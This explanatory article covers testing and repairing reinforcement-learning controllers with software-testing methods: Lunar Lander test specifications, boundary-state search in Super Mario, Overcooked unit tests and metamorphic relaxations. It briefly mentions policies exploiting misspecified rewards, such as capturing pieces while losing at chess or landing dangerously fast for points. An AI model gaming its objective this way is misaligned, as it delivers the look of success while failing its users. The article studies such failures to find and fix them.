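# Testing and repairing learned controllers with methods from software engineering

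## Learned controllers and the practices borrowed from software testing

A learned controller is a neural network that chooses the actions of a robot, a vehicle or a character in a game. At each step of the task, it takes in measurements of the situation, such as positions and speeds, and returns an action. Researchers call this function from observation to action a policy. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the policy performs well, so the program's logic "has been learned rather than 'coded'", as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) put it in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*.

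Over decades, programmers have developed ways to make ordinary software dependable. They write test cases, run programs on automatically altered inputs (fuzzing), rerun old tests after every change and repair what fails. Researchers are now adapting these practices for policies. This work is recent. Mazouni and colleagues selected 18 papers published between 2018 and early 2023, and more than half dated from 2022 or later.

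### How engineers train a policy

A convenient example is *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft task in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's open-source collection of simulated tasks. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. At each time step, the policy receives eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The policy then chooses one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. A run, called an episode, ends when the craft crashes, drifts off the screen or comes to rest.

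In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, using a reward, a single number that the simulator returns after each step. The lander's reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3, a safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. The Farama Foundation counts an episode as a solution if its rewards total at least 200 points.

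The mathematical framework for all this is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) set out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The lander's eight numbers nearly meet this condition in still air, but not when the simulator's wind option is on, because the gusts follow a function that the eight numbers leave out. The policy then works from an observation, which is a partial view of the state.

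Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 points 300 steps ahead adds only about 5 points to the current return. This is one reason designers add the smaller rewards along the way.

Many methods get at the best policy through a quantity called Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

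Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. For the lander, a network takes in the eight numbers and outputs four values, one for each action, and the policy picks the action with the largest value. At first the values are meaningless and the craft tumbles. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm compares the network's estimate for a step with the reward that followed plus the discounted best value in the next state, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Training can take millions of steps.

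The reward guides what the controller learns, and it is easy to get wrong. Sutton and Barto describe a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even if it loses the game. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with a spacecraft, which may hit the surface at high speed if the reward puts too much weight on a fast landing.

Imitation does not need a score. An expert flies the craft while a recorder stores each observation and the action the expert took, and the network learns to predict the action from the observation. Lecturers at Stanford (2026) write this as ordinary regression, finding the parameters θ that minimise the average of ‖a − π_θ(s)‖² over the recorded pairs, where a is the expert's action in state s and π_θ(s) is the network's. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia,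 2026), the most compelling results in robot manipulation so far have come from large-scale imitation, on tasks such as folding clothes and making coffee.

The method's weakness, as IEEE's *Imitation learning* explains, is that the network trains on states the expert visited but in use enters states produced by its own imperfect actions. A careful pilot rarely lets the lander tilt far. A network copying that pilot corrects slightly late, lets the lander tilt further than the pilot ever did, and has no example of how to recover, so its next correction is likely to be worse. Engineers can also combine the two kinds of training, using demonstrations to give the policy a decent start and trial and error to improve it.

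### Dependability, faults and failures

An average score is a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on a controller. A lander with an excellent average may still crash on one flight in fifty, always after the same sort of push. Computer scientists have a settled vocabulary for this kind of concern, and its standard statement is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines dependability both as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted" and as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The second definition is more useful for a learned controller, because the system will sometimes fail and applying the definition means deciding how often and how severely it may do so.

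Dependability covers several attributes, of which reliability and safety matter most here. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can have one without the other. For example, a lander that hovers until time runs out is safe but unreliable, because it never lands.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three things that people often call "bugs". A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error can disappear without causing a failure.

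Suppose the lander rarely tilted steeply to the left near the ground during training, and the network ranks the wrong engine highest in that situation. This defect is the fault, and it stays dormant through a thousand upright descents. Then a hard initial push leads to a steep left tilt near the ground, and the network's largest output is for the wrong engine, which is an error. Later actions may still right the craft if it has enough height left. Otherwise, the error leads to a failure when the craft hits the ground.

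The words "adjudged or hypothesized" mean that a fault is somebody's judgment about what caused a failure. In a conventional program, people usually blame a few lines of code. For the crashed lander, an investigator could blame the network's parameters, the reward, the training flights that never covered steep tilts, or the simulator. The written requirement can also be at fault. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, so a system can meet its specification and still fail its users. For example, a policy could collect its 200 points with a touchdown no real spacecraft would survive.

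### How a software team tests and fixes

Suppose a user reports that a function for finding the number of days in February returns 28 for the year 2000 instead of 29. A careful programmer first writes a test that calls the function with 2000 and checks that the result is 29. The test fails, as expected. The programmer then finds the line at fault, which treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. Deleting the condition about 100 makes the new test pass. But when the programmer reruns the whole collection of tests, an old one for 1900 fails, because 1900 was not a leap year and the function now returns 29 for it. The correct patch restores the condition and adds an exception for years divisible by 400. Every test then passes, and the new one is kept in the collection permanently.

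Kent Beck, who popularised writing tests before code, gives much the same sequence for building new features. In *Canon TDD*, he tells programmers to list the scenarios they want to cover, turn exactly one into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all previous ones pass, and go back to the list. In lecture slides on the method, Anderson (2016) includes running all the tests and seeing the new one fail before changing the code. Skipping this step is risky because a test that passes before the fix exists may not be checking anything.

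The dependability literature uses its own names for the same steps. Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of faults into verification, diagnosis and correction. They call the final rerun, which checks that the correction had no undesired consequences, "nonregression verification". A regression is behaviour that was right before an update and wrong after it, as happened with the year 1900.

### What the routine takes for granted

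The February example goes smoothly because it meets four conditions that programmers seldom have to think about, all of which are harder to meet with a learned controller.

A test needs a way to judge whether the output is correct, which testers call an oracle. When a program computes the number of days in February, the test can compare its output with the calendar. For the lander, no reference book lists the correct engine to fire at a given height, speed and tilt, and several choices may be equally good. People can usually specify the outcome they want from a whole episode, but that outcome depends on hundreds of actions in a row. Much of the existing work on checking neural networks is of limited help here because, as Mazouni and colleagues point out, it mostly examines single calls to the network, such as classifying one image.

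Runs have to be repeatable, because a failure that comes and goes with the same code is hard to diagnose. Random numbers and time-dependent code often cause this problem in ordinary software too. Fuchsia's *Testing best practices*, a guide for developers of a Google operating system, recommends that programmers always provide a way to fix the random seed, the number from which a generator derives its whole sequence. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* shows how to do this in a simulator, where resetting the lander with a chosen seed brings back the same initial push. Even so, version 3 of the lander had to correct non-deterministic behaviour that arose because the program did not completely clear away the previous simulated world. A physical robot has no seed to fix. But failures in ordinary software can also be hard to repeat. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults remaining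 in large, complex programs are "elusive", with triggers that are rare and hard to reproduce.

The parts have to be readable. The programmer found the faulty line by reading the code and seeing that its rule for leap years was wrong. An engineer can print out every parameter of the lander's network but will find no number that stands for "steep left tilt near the ground". Agia describes this opacity as an obstacle to diagnosing and systematically debugging robot policies, since it hides why a policy succeeds as well as why it fails.

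Each change needs to have limited effects. A patch to the February function cannot alter how the same program prints invoices, unless the invoices call that function. Programmers try to keep code separated in this way, and testing encourages it further. Google's *Testing Overview* credits automated tests with producing more modular software. The lander's network is not divided into separate parts like this. Sutton and Barto note that when there are too many states to give each its own table entry, the learner must use a function with fewer parameters than states. Each parameter then affects many states, so an adjustment that corrects the steep left tilt may also change what the policy does in a gentle upright descent. An engineer cannot simply remove this sharing, because it lets the policy handle positions it has never met.

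### The comparison with rewriting code from scratch

These differences help explain why developers have rarely used repair in reinforcement learning. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A developer trains a policy and evaluates it. If the result is not good enough, the developer adjusts the reward or the hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm, such as how large a correction to make at each update) and retrains from the beginning. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues compare this to "writing code from scratch every time test cases fail" in software development.

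Tappler and colleagues point out that researchers report the number of steps in the final training run and leave out the runs they discarded. If a policy reportedly took two million steps but needed ten attempts of that length, it really took twenty million. They add that engineers routinely reuse and retrain vision networks. Tappler and colleagues knew of no such habit in reinforcement learning, and of no earlier work on repairing a policy after testing had exposed a weakness.

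The comparison is a little unfair to the developer who restarts, because the reward function and the training settings are readable text that the developer keeps and edits between runs. In this view, the training script is the source code, the network is the compiled program, and a restart is closer to recompiling after an edit than to starting with an empty file. But a compiler turns a one-line edit into a predictable change in the program, usually within seconds or minutes. Training takes millions of steps, and the new network may handle the steep tilt correctly but fail somewhere the old one never did. Under either comparison, the developer discards a policy that worked in most situations to try to fix the few in which it failed.

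Tappler and colleagues propose to keep the policy and repair it in a loop. They test it, train it further on examples of safe behaviour near the failures, and test it again, repeating the process if it still fails. Before each repair, someone has to judge whether the policy could have avoided the failure, which is easy in the February case and often hard for a controller. Say a tester starts the lander low and tilted, and it crashes. If no sequence of engine firings could have saved it from that position, the crash is no evidence against the policy, and training on it would be wasted effort. If a better choice would have saved it, an engineer changes the policy's parameters and tests the same start again. The engineer then retests all the other starts from which the old policy landed safely, because the repaired policy may crash from one of them.

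## What a test case for a learned controller is

A test for the February function consists of an input, the year 2000, and an expected output, 29. For the lander, engineers rarely know the correct output for a single set of measurements, so they usually test a whole run. The input is the starting situation, and the test passes or fails depending on what happens during the run.

Gross and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that starts at a high altitude with limited fuel. It passes if it lands without crashing or running out, and the tester never has to say when the engines should fire. (Running this test would take a modified simulator, because the Farama Foundation gives the standard lander infinite fuel.)

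Such a test has more parts than the February test. The tester has to choose the environment's settings, the state in which the policy takes control, how long it keeps control and what counts as a failure. If the run involves chance, the tester also has to decide how many times to repeat it. Any of these choices can change the verdict. For example, a lander that drifts slowly towards the edge of the screen may pass a test of 50 steps and fail one of 500.

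Most of the lander's possible starts lead to gentle descents that any decent policy will manage, so testers look for difficult situations, either with a search program or by hand.

### Finding dangerous situations by search

Testers of ordinary software pay close attention to boundaries, the points where the correct behaviour changes. If a program accepts customers aged 18 and over, a tester will try 17, 18 and 19 before trying 45. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Cordoba and colleagues applied this idea to policies. Their tests start in positions where a wrong move leads to a safety violation but a right one still avoids it. They tried the method on *Super Mario Bros.*, a video game in which Mario runs and jumps past pits and enemies, and counted losing a life as a safety violation.

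The method first finds one way to complete the level without using the policy. A depth-first search tries an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. When Mario dies or the search reaches a state it has already visited, it backtracks to the most recent state with an untried action. Checking for visited states prevents endless loops. The search stops the first time Mario reaches the end of the level. The successful sequence is the reference trace, which doesn't have to be fast or elegant.

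Suppose the search makes Mario run off the edge of a pit. Once he is falling, he dies whether he runs or jumps, so the search backtracks to the last point on solid ground. From there it tries a jump, Mario clears the pit, and the search continues. The last point on solid ground is a boundary state, because some continuations from it end in a safety violation and at least one does not. The search produces a list of these states as a by-product, since they are the points on the reference trace to which it had to backtrack.

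Formally, a state is "bad" if every policy starting from it reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state s is not bad, but some action a can lead from it to a bad state s′, so that P(s′ | s, a) > 0. The search only approximates this definition, because it used just two actions, running fast to the right and jumping to the right. It may have treated some states as bad that an agent able to turn back could survive, so some boundary states may be less dangerous than they appear. None of them is bad, though, because the reference trace got past them all.

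Chance complicates the search, since the same action in the same state can have different results. The search therefore repeats each action. If a result has probability p, then n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so seeing it at least once with confidence c takes

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For a result that occurs one time in ten, 90% confidence takes 22 attempts. This is the confidence for a single result, and a search through thousands of states at that level will still miss some.

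The search took a few minutes on a standard laptop, while training the agents took several days on a dedicated cluster.

### Handing control to the policy

Each boundary state provides one test. The test program starts the level from the beginning and replays the reference trace's actions up to the boundary state. The policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps, 40 in the 2022 experiments. The test fails if Mario dies within those steps and passes otherwise. Because the program replays the actions, the tester does not need a way to place Mario in the middle of a level.

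If a test has too few steps, a policy can pass while running towards a pit it has not yet reached. Tappler, Cano Cordoba and colleagues therefore recommend many more steps than the shortest path to the next unsafe state. But if the test is too long, the run continues into the next dangerous spot, and one weakness can make two tests fail. In their 2024 paper on repair, Tappler and colleagues ended each test before the next boundary state to keep the tests independent.

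A pass only means that Mario survived. An agent that gets stuck against an obstacle for 40 steps also passes, much like the lander that hovers until time runs out. Among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the one with the fewest safety violations also earned the lowest reward. Checking whether an agent can finish the level requires a separate test.

Because outcomes are random, the program ran every test ten times and recorded the fraction of failures. Ten runs is a small sample, and in one experiment a test at the eleventh boundary state produced failures in a small suite but none when it ran again in a larger one. A test with a 10% chance of failing on each run has about a 35% chance of passing all ten, so ten passes are weak evidence of reliability unless someone calculates which failure rates they rule out.

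The larger suites add tests around each boundary state. One kind starts the policy a few steps before or after that state on the reference trace. These tests stay on the successful path, because crossing the boundary would leave Mario in a position where every policy fails. In ordinary software, a tester would cross the boundary deliberately, for example to check that a program with a minimum age of 18 rejects a 17-year-old. The added Mario tests revealed failures at two boundary states where the basic suite had revealed none.

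The other kind goes back k steps from a boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With four actions and k = 2, this makes 16 tests for each boundary state. Some sequences may send Mario over the edge before the policy takes over. The method discards a test if the replayed actions consistently end the episode, but Mario is still alive while he is falling, so some failures in this suite may be unavoidable.

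Tappler, Cano Cordoba and colleagues tested three agents that differed in the actions available to them. Each had trained for 80,000 episodes, twice the number suggested in the tutorial they came from. Every suite found safety violations in every agent. In the basic suite, the agent with two actions failed about 10% of the time and the one with the most actions about 38%. That agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training. On the game's second level, which has more boundary states, even the safest agent failed almost every time at several of them.

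The three agents could be run on the same tests because the tests came from the game and not from any agent's behaviour. Most methods instead produce suites tailored to the policy under test, as Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*.

In 2024, Tappler and colleagues added a small disturbance to the tests. At each step after the policy takes over, the program ignores the policy with probability 0.01 and picks an action at random. This takes Mario into nearby states that the policy would not have entered by itself, so the same suite covers more states. It also tests whether the policy leaves a margin for error, since a policy that always jumps at the last possible moment is more likely to die from one wrong action than a policy that jumps early. In a 40-step test, about a third of runs would contain at least one random choice. A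 failure doesn't always show a fault in the policy, though, because a random action immediately after the handover can kill Mario in a position that the tester, not the policy, put him in.

### Hand-written tests for a cooking game

The search works only if a program can recognise failure, which is easy when failure means losing a life. Many requirements, such as getting out of a colleague's way, are harder to check automatically. For these, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses handwritten tests modelled on software unit tests.

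The test environment was a simplified research version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooking. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The agent controls one chef and is meant to work with a human who controls the other. The partner is therefore part of the test situation, because the agent should behave differently in the same kitchen if the partner is about to serve a soup than if the partner has left the keyboard.

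Knott and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first was to have a program search for the partner behaviour that made the agent do worst, but such a partner could stand at the serving counter so that nobody scored, which would reveal nothing about the agent. The second was to have the agents play with real people. They tried this, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

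The tests fall into three categories. In "state robustness" tests, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In "agent robustness" tests, the right response depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current scene. In "agent robustness with memory" tests, the agent should need to remember what the partner has been doing. The table gives two examples of each.

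| Category | Situation | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and serve it |
| State | The agent is holding an object it cannot use | Put it down on a counter |
| Partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
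| Partner, with memory | The partner does not move | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

To write a test, Knott and colleagues began with a general situation, such as a partner who has stopped playing. They then looked for one or two specific scenes in which any person could see what the agent should do, and added a time limit. In one scene, the partner already holds a dish and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for the pot. If the partner's hands were empty, fetching either a dish or an onion could be correct, so that scene would not make a usable test. They dropped situations for which they found no clear scene, but say these situations were fairly rare. Finally, they watched trained agents play, played with them in deliberately odd ways, and turned what they noticed into further tests.

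This procedure uses only scenes in which the next useful action is obvious, so it avoids the problem of judging single actions. But the suite therefore leaves out the ambiguous moments in which two cooks have to guess each other's intentions.

For each situation, Knott and colleagues wrote several versions with the chefs and loose objects in different places. In ordinary software, one or two tests would usually be enough, because a programmer can read the code and see what it ignores. A function that removes an item from a shopping basket, for example, does not need testing with the other items in every possible order. Nobody can read a network this way. Moving an unrelated onion along the counter changes the network's input and may change its action, and Knott and colleagues had seen irrelevant dishes on the counters cause policies to fail. An agent could therefore pass or fail a single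 version by luck, so the average over several versions is a steadier measure of whether it can handle the situation.

### Test scores and average reward

Knott and colleagues varied the simulated partners their agents trained with and the states training episodes started from. They ran the tests 50 times to get each score, and no agent scored above 65%.

Low scores can mean that the agents are poor or that the tests are unreasonable. To find out which, Knott and colleagues gave the same tests to a planner, a hand-designed program that lists the tasks to be done, chooses one and works out how to do it. With its most capable settings, the planner scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the tests with memory, which is good evidence that the tests can be passed.

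The last figure is odd, however, because the planner has almost no memory. It only tracks whether it has been stuck for a while, and moves at random when it has. An agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests without remembering anything about its partner, perhaps by always doing the most urgent task itself. If so, a trained agent's low score on these tests does not necessarily indicate poor memory.

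The tests were meant to reveal things that average reward does not, so Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not met in training. Half were networks that imitated human players and half were versions of the planner. The two measures diverged most clearly when training episodes began from states recorded in games between humans. This change raised test scores in almost every category, but average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitation partners and fell for those trained with planners.

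By contrast, training with a mixture of imitation partners and planners, instead of imitation partners alone, raised average reward but left test scores about the same. The gain in reward is less impressive than it looks, because it came entirely from one of the four kitchens and was measured with a similar mixture of partners. The two measures can improve together, as they did when training used many imitation partners instead of one.

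The connection was closer in the Mario experiments. Across agents, stages of training and test suites, Tappler, Cano Cordoba and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.7 between how often an agent failed and how much reward it collected. Some connection is to be expected, because dying in the game loses points and ends the run. But when the researchers made the penalty for dying relatively larger by lowering the rewards for progress, the resulting agents failed more safety tests in all but one comparison.

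The Overcooked scores date from 2021 and come from agents that each trained in a single kitchen, so the 65% is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Later work also casts doubt on what the partner tests measured. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents in Overcooked fail with unfamiliar partners mainly because they met too few of the game's states in training. This is consistent with Knott and colleagues' finding that more varied starting states helped. An agent that fails to make way for a stubborn partner may never have been in that part of the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable for measuring coordination with unfamiliar partners and built a new version in which broad experience of the states is not enough.

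Newer evaluations often report average reward instead of passes and failures. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) pairs an agent with 12 unfamiliar partners and runs each pairing for five episodes, then five more with the two chefs' starting positions swapped, for a total of 120 episodes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) likewise gives average returns for each kitchen.

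Other researchers also test with deliberately awkward partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) switches the partner's strategy halfway through the episode, after which reward drops notably. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) makes the partner repeat one fixed action, such as moving in a single direction, with a set probability, and averages 200 runs at each probability. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses partners that cannot do certain jobs, such as cutting ingredients or delivering dishes. These evaluations resemble the tests with a motionless partner, but they produce a score, so somebody still has to decide how large a drop counts as a failure.

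### Coding a test around reset and step

For each situation a tester finds, a program has to set it up, run the policy and determine whether the policy passed. Most reinforcement learning simulators offer the same two functions for this, described on the reference page for Gymnasium's *Env*. `reset` begins an episode and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward and two flags. The flag `terminated` means that the task itself has ended, for example in a crash, and `truncated` usually means that time has run out.

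*Gimitest*, the open-source tool that Gross and colleagues built, attaches extra functions before and after these two. Some of them change the situation and others check it. When a policy chooses an action, the program runs a configuration function and a test function, then the simulator's own `step`, then another test function and another configuration function. It treats `reset` in a similar way. The tester fills in only the functions that a particular test needs and leaves the simulator's code alone. A test of how the lander copes with a hard push needs two of them, as in this outline:

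```python
class HardPush(GTest):
    def post_reset_configuration(self, next_state):
        ...  # replace the random push with the chosen one

    def post_step_test(self, ...):
        ...  # check for a crash, an exit, a landing or a time-out

env = gym.make("LunarLander-v3")
EnvDecorator.decorate(env, HardPush())
```

The first function corresponds to entering 2000 in the February test, and the second corresponds to comparing the answer with 29. The second function runs after every step, so it can also check conditions that must hold throughout the flight, such as a limit on speed near the ground. The same setup can disturb the policy during a run, for example by adding noise to its altitude readings.

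Gross and colleagues used the tool on a publicly available, well-trained lander policy. They kept the terrain fixed and varied only the initial push, from −1,000 to 1,000 units horizontally and vertically. A run failed if the craft crashed or left the screen. The policy landed safely after most pushes, but random testing showed that it was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. According to *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an older version of the simulator, ordinary episodes draw their pushes from the same range, so the failures came from starting conditions that could also occur in normal use. The tool cannot run tests in parallel, and its developers have not yet studied it with external simulators such as CARLA, which simulates driving.

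### A lander test from specification to verdict

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a policy can handle a hard push down and to the right. The engineer writes the following specification before running anything, because a limit chosen afterwards could make almost any policy pass:

- The terrain is the same in every run, gravity has its default value and there is no wind.
- The initial push is 900 units to the right and 900 units down.
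- The policy controls the craft from the first observation until the episode ends, or for at most 1,000 steps.
- A run is unsafe if the craft crashes or leaves the screen. It is successful only if the craft comes to rest on the pad.
- In 50 runs, at most 5% may be unsafe and at most 5% may be unsuccessful.

In *lunar_lander.py*, `reset` applies a random push and then simulates one step with the engines off, so the craft is already moving when the tester's function runs. To set a chosen push, that function has to put the craft back where it started, apply the push and simulate another step with the engines off. Otherwise, the policy will base its first action on the wrong push.

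Repeating the run is also difficult because a single random number generator determines the terrain, the push and a variation in every engine firing, which can raise or lower the main engine's thrust by up to 50%. If the engineer uses the same seed each time and the policy always chooses its highest-valued action, all 50 runs will be identical. Changing the seed varies the engines but also changes the terrain and the push. To vary only the engines, the engineer can reset with the same seed every time and then give the simulator a new random number generator before the policy takes over.

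The program then determines how the episode ended. The `terminated` flag is true whether the craft has crashed, left the screen or come to rest. The Farama Foundation sets the final reward to −100 for a crash or an exit and +100 for coming to rest, so the program uses the reward to identify a craft that came to rest. The craft may have come to rest beside the pad, so the program also checks that its horizontal position is between −0.2 and 0.2, the pad's limits in the source code. If the `truncated` flag is true and `terminated` is false, the craft was still moving after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time.

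If 45 of the 50 runs end on the pad, three end beside it, one ends with the craft still hovering when time runs out, and one ends in a crash, then one run in 50 (2%) is unsafe and the policy meets the safety limit. But five runs (10%) are unsuccessful, so the policy misses the landing limit and fails the whole test.

The engineer can replay the crash by saving the seed of that run's random generator. The crash may not be the policy's fault, though. In a boundary test, the reference trace shows that the failure was avoidable, but here nobody has yet shown that any sequence of engine firings could have saved the lander, given the push and the variations in thrust.

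## Deciding whether a failure is the controller's fault

The lander's crash in the last test may have been unavoidable. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) used a search program to examine the situations in which a well-trained lander policy crashed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable.

A run can also go wrong without a crash. A robot arm may finish its job but use far more energy than it needs, and a test that only checks whether the job got done will pass it. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* describes this gap in current tests of robots that follow instructions given in words. Even when testers measure quality, they may not be able to say which behaviour is correct. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers that balance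 a pendulum. One takes 10 seconds on average and overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while the other takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5. Each is better in one respect, so neither can be used as the standard for judging the other.

Software testers call this difficulty in judging behaviour the oracle problem.

### What counts as a bug

A policy deserves blame for a bad result only if some other policy would have done better. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, turn this idea into a definition. The tester first chooses an objective, such as avoiding crashes or reaching a goal at the lowest cost. Let V^π(s) be the result that policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) the best result that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug if

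|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

A "bug" here is therefore a situation in which the policy does worse than the best possible policy would, not a defect in a particular part of the network. Suppose a policy crashes in 2% of runs after a certain push. The push is a bug if the best possible policy would crash in only 1% of those runs, but not if it would also crash in 2%.

The test objective can be simpler than the training reward. A driving policy may have learned to balance speed, comfort and safety, but a tester can choose to check only for collisions. The policy must avoid those, while it need not always find the fastest route.

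The definition covers everything that happens after the starting state, so it does not identify which action caused the failure. Steinmetz and colleagues use an example to explain why they did not judge each action separately. A robot is in one of two adjoining rooms, each with its own exit, and the objective ignores how long the robot takes to leave. From either room, going into the other room and leaving from there is a good plan. But a policy that always goes into the other room never leaves. Judging each action separately would miss this mistake, because each action is part of a successful plan.

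To apply the definition exactly, a tester needs V*(s), the best result achievable from state s, and finding it means solving the task from that state. Engineers usually train a policy because they have no program that can do this quickly enough to serve as the controller.

A tester can often confirm a bug without knowing the best possible result, by finding one solution better than the controller's. In the Mario tests, the reference trace proved that Mario could survive each boundary state. Showing that a state is not a bug is much harder, because the tester has to rule out every alternative. Practical oracles therefore confirm some bugs and leave the other cases undecided.

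### Looking for a better plan

Researchers in automated planning use heuristics, which are quick estimates of the cost of reaching a goal. Some heuristics are optimistic, meaning they never exceed the true lowest cost. For a delivery robot, the straight-line distance to the customer is an optimistic estimate. If the robot's policy takes a 20-metre route to a customer 12 metres away, a tester may suspect a bug.

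But a wall might make the policy's 20-metre route the shortest one possible. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that optimistic estimates of the lowest cost cannot help confirm bugs, even when the tester also compares the policy's results from two different states. To confirm a bug, the tester needs an upper bound on the lowest cost that is below the policy's cost. In practice, this means finding an actual shorter route, such as one of 17 metres.

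Several methods can search for a better plan than the policy's. The existing program Aras takes the policy's plan and tries to shorten it. Another method, lookahead, tries different actions for up to two steps and then lets the policy finish from each resulting state. If one of these runs reaches the goal at a lower cost than the original run, or reaches it when the original run did not, the starting state is a bug. Lookahead is easy to apply, but it relies on the policy under test to complete the plan, so it misses failures that take more than two better actions to fix.

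Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural network policies on ten kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. In seven of them, every action could be undone, so any state from which the policy failed to reach the goal was a bug. The policy never failed in one of the seven, and in the other six lookahead confirmed 20% to 98% of the failures as bugs, depending on the puzzle. In two others, Floortile and MatchingBlocksworld, a wrong move could make the goal unreachable, so the researchers wrote programs that determined which states were solvable. Only 4.6% of the policy's failures in Floortile and 1.1% in MatchingBlocksworld were avoidable, so almost all the reports would have been false alarms if a tester had counted every failure as a bug.

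These puzzles have exact written rules and no random events. Planning programs like Aras depend on both properties, so they cannot be applied directly to a physical robot or a driving simulator, which has neither property.

### Comparing a policy with itself on an easier problem

Testers of ordinary software sometimes check a program without knowing any correct output. Mazouni and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two numbers. It should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a), so if the results differ, the program has a mistake. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

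For a policy, it is harder to say how the output should change. One rule from earlier work on driving requires the car to slow down by 25% in rain, but writing such a rule takes knowledge of driving. Eniser and colleagues avoid specifying actions by comparing the policy's results on two versions of a problem, one of which is at least as easy as the other. If the policy solves the harder version but fails the easier one, it has a bug.

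For example, a robot on a grid must get from S to G without stepping into a pit, marked X. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and its policy receives the whole grid as input.

```
Harder grid     Easier grid
S . . .         S . . .
. X X .         . . X .
. . . G         . . . G
```

On the harder grid, the policy takes the robot along the top row and down the right-hand side to G. On the easier grid, it moves the robot down one square and then right twice, into the remaining pit. The route along the top row is still open, so the fall was avoidable. The tester doesn't have to work out a route to know this, because filling in a pit cannot block a route that was open before.

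Eniser and colleagues call the easier state a relaxation of the harder one. Formally, state t relaxes state s if, for every policy starting from s, there is a policy starting from t that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same random events. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If t relaxes s and the policy under test fails more often from t than from s, then

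F*(t) ≤ F*(s) ≤ F(π, s) < F(π, t)

Some other policy would therefore fail less often from t, so t is a bug. The tester only has to estimate the two probabilities for the policy under test, not F*.

In practice, the program often starts from a failure. It makes the failed situation slightly harder in up to 500 random ways, and if the policy succeeds on any of these versions, the original failure was avoidable. Small changes work best because a policy that failed a test will probably also fail a much harder one, which doesn't show whether the original failure was avoidable.

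Eniser and colleagues experimented on three simulated tasks, each of which they could make easier. They removed a car ahead in a two-lane highway game written for the study, lowered the ground for the lander, and smoothed the ground for a two-legged walking robot. The highway game was small enough for them to compute every bug exactly, and their method found an average of 553 of the 589 bugs, or 94%.

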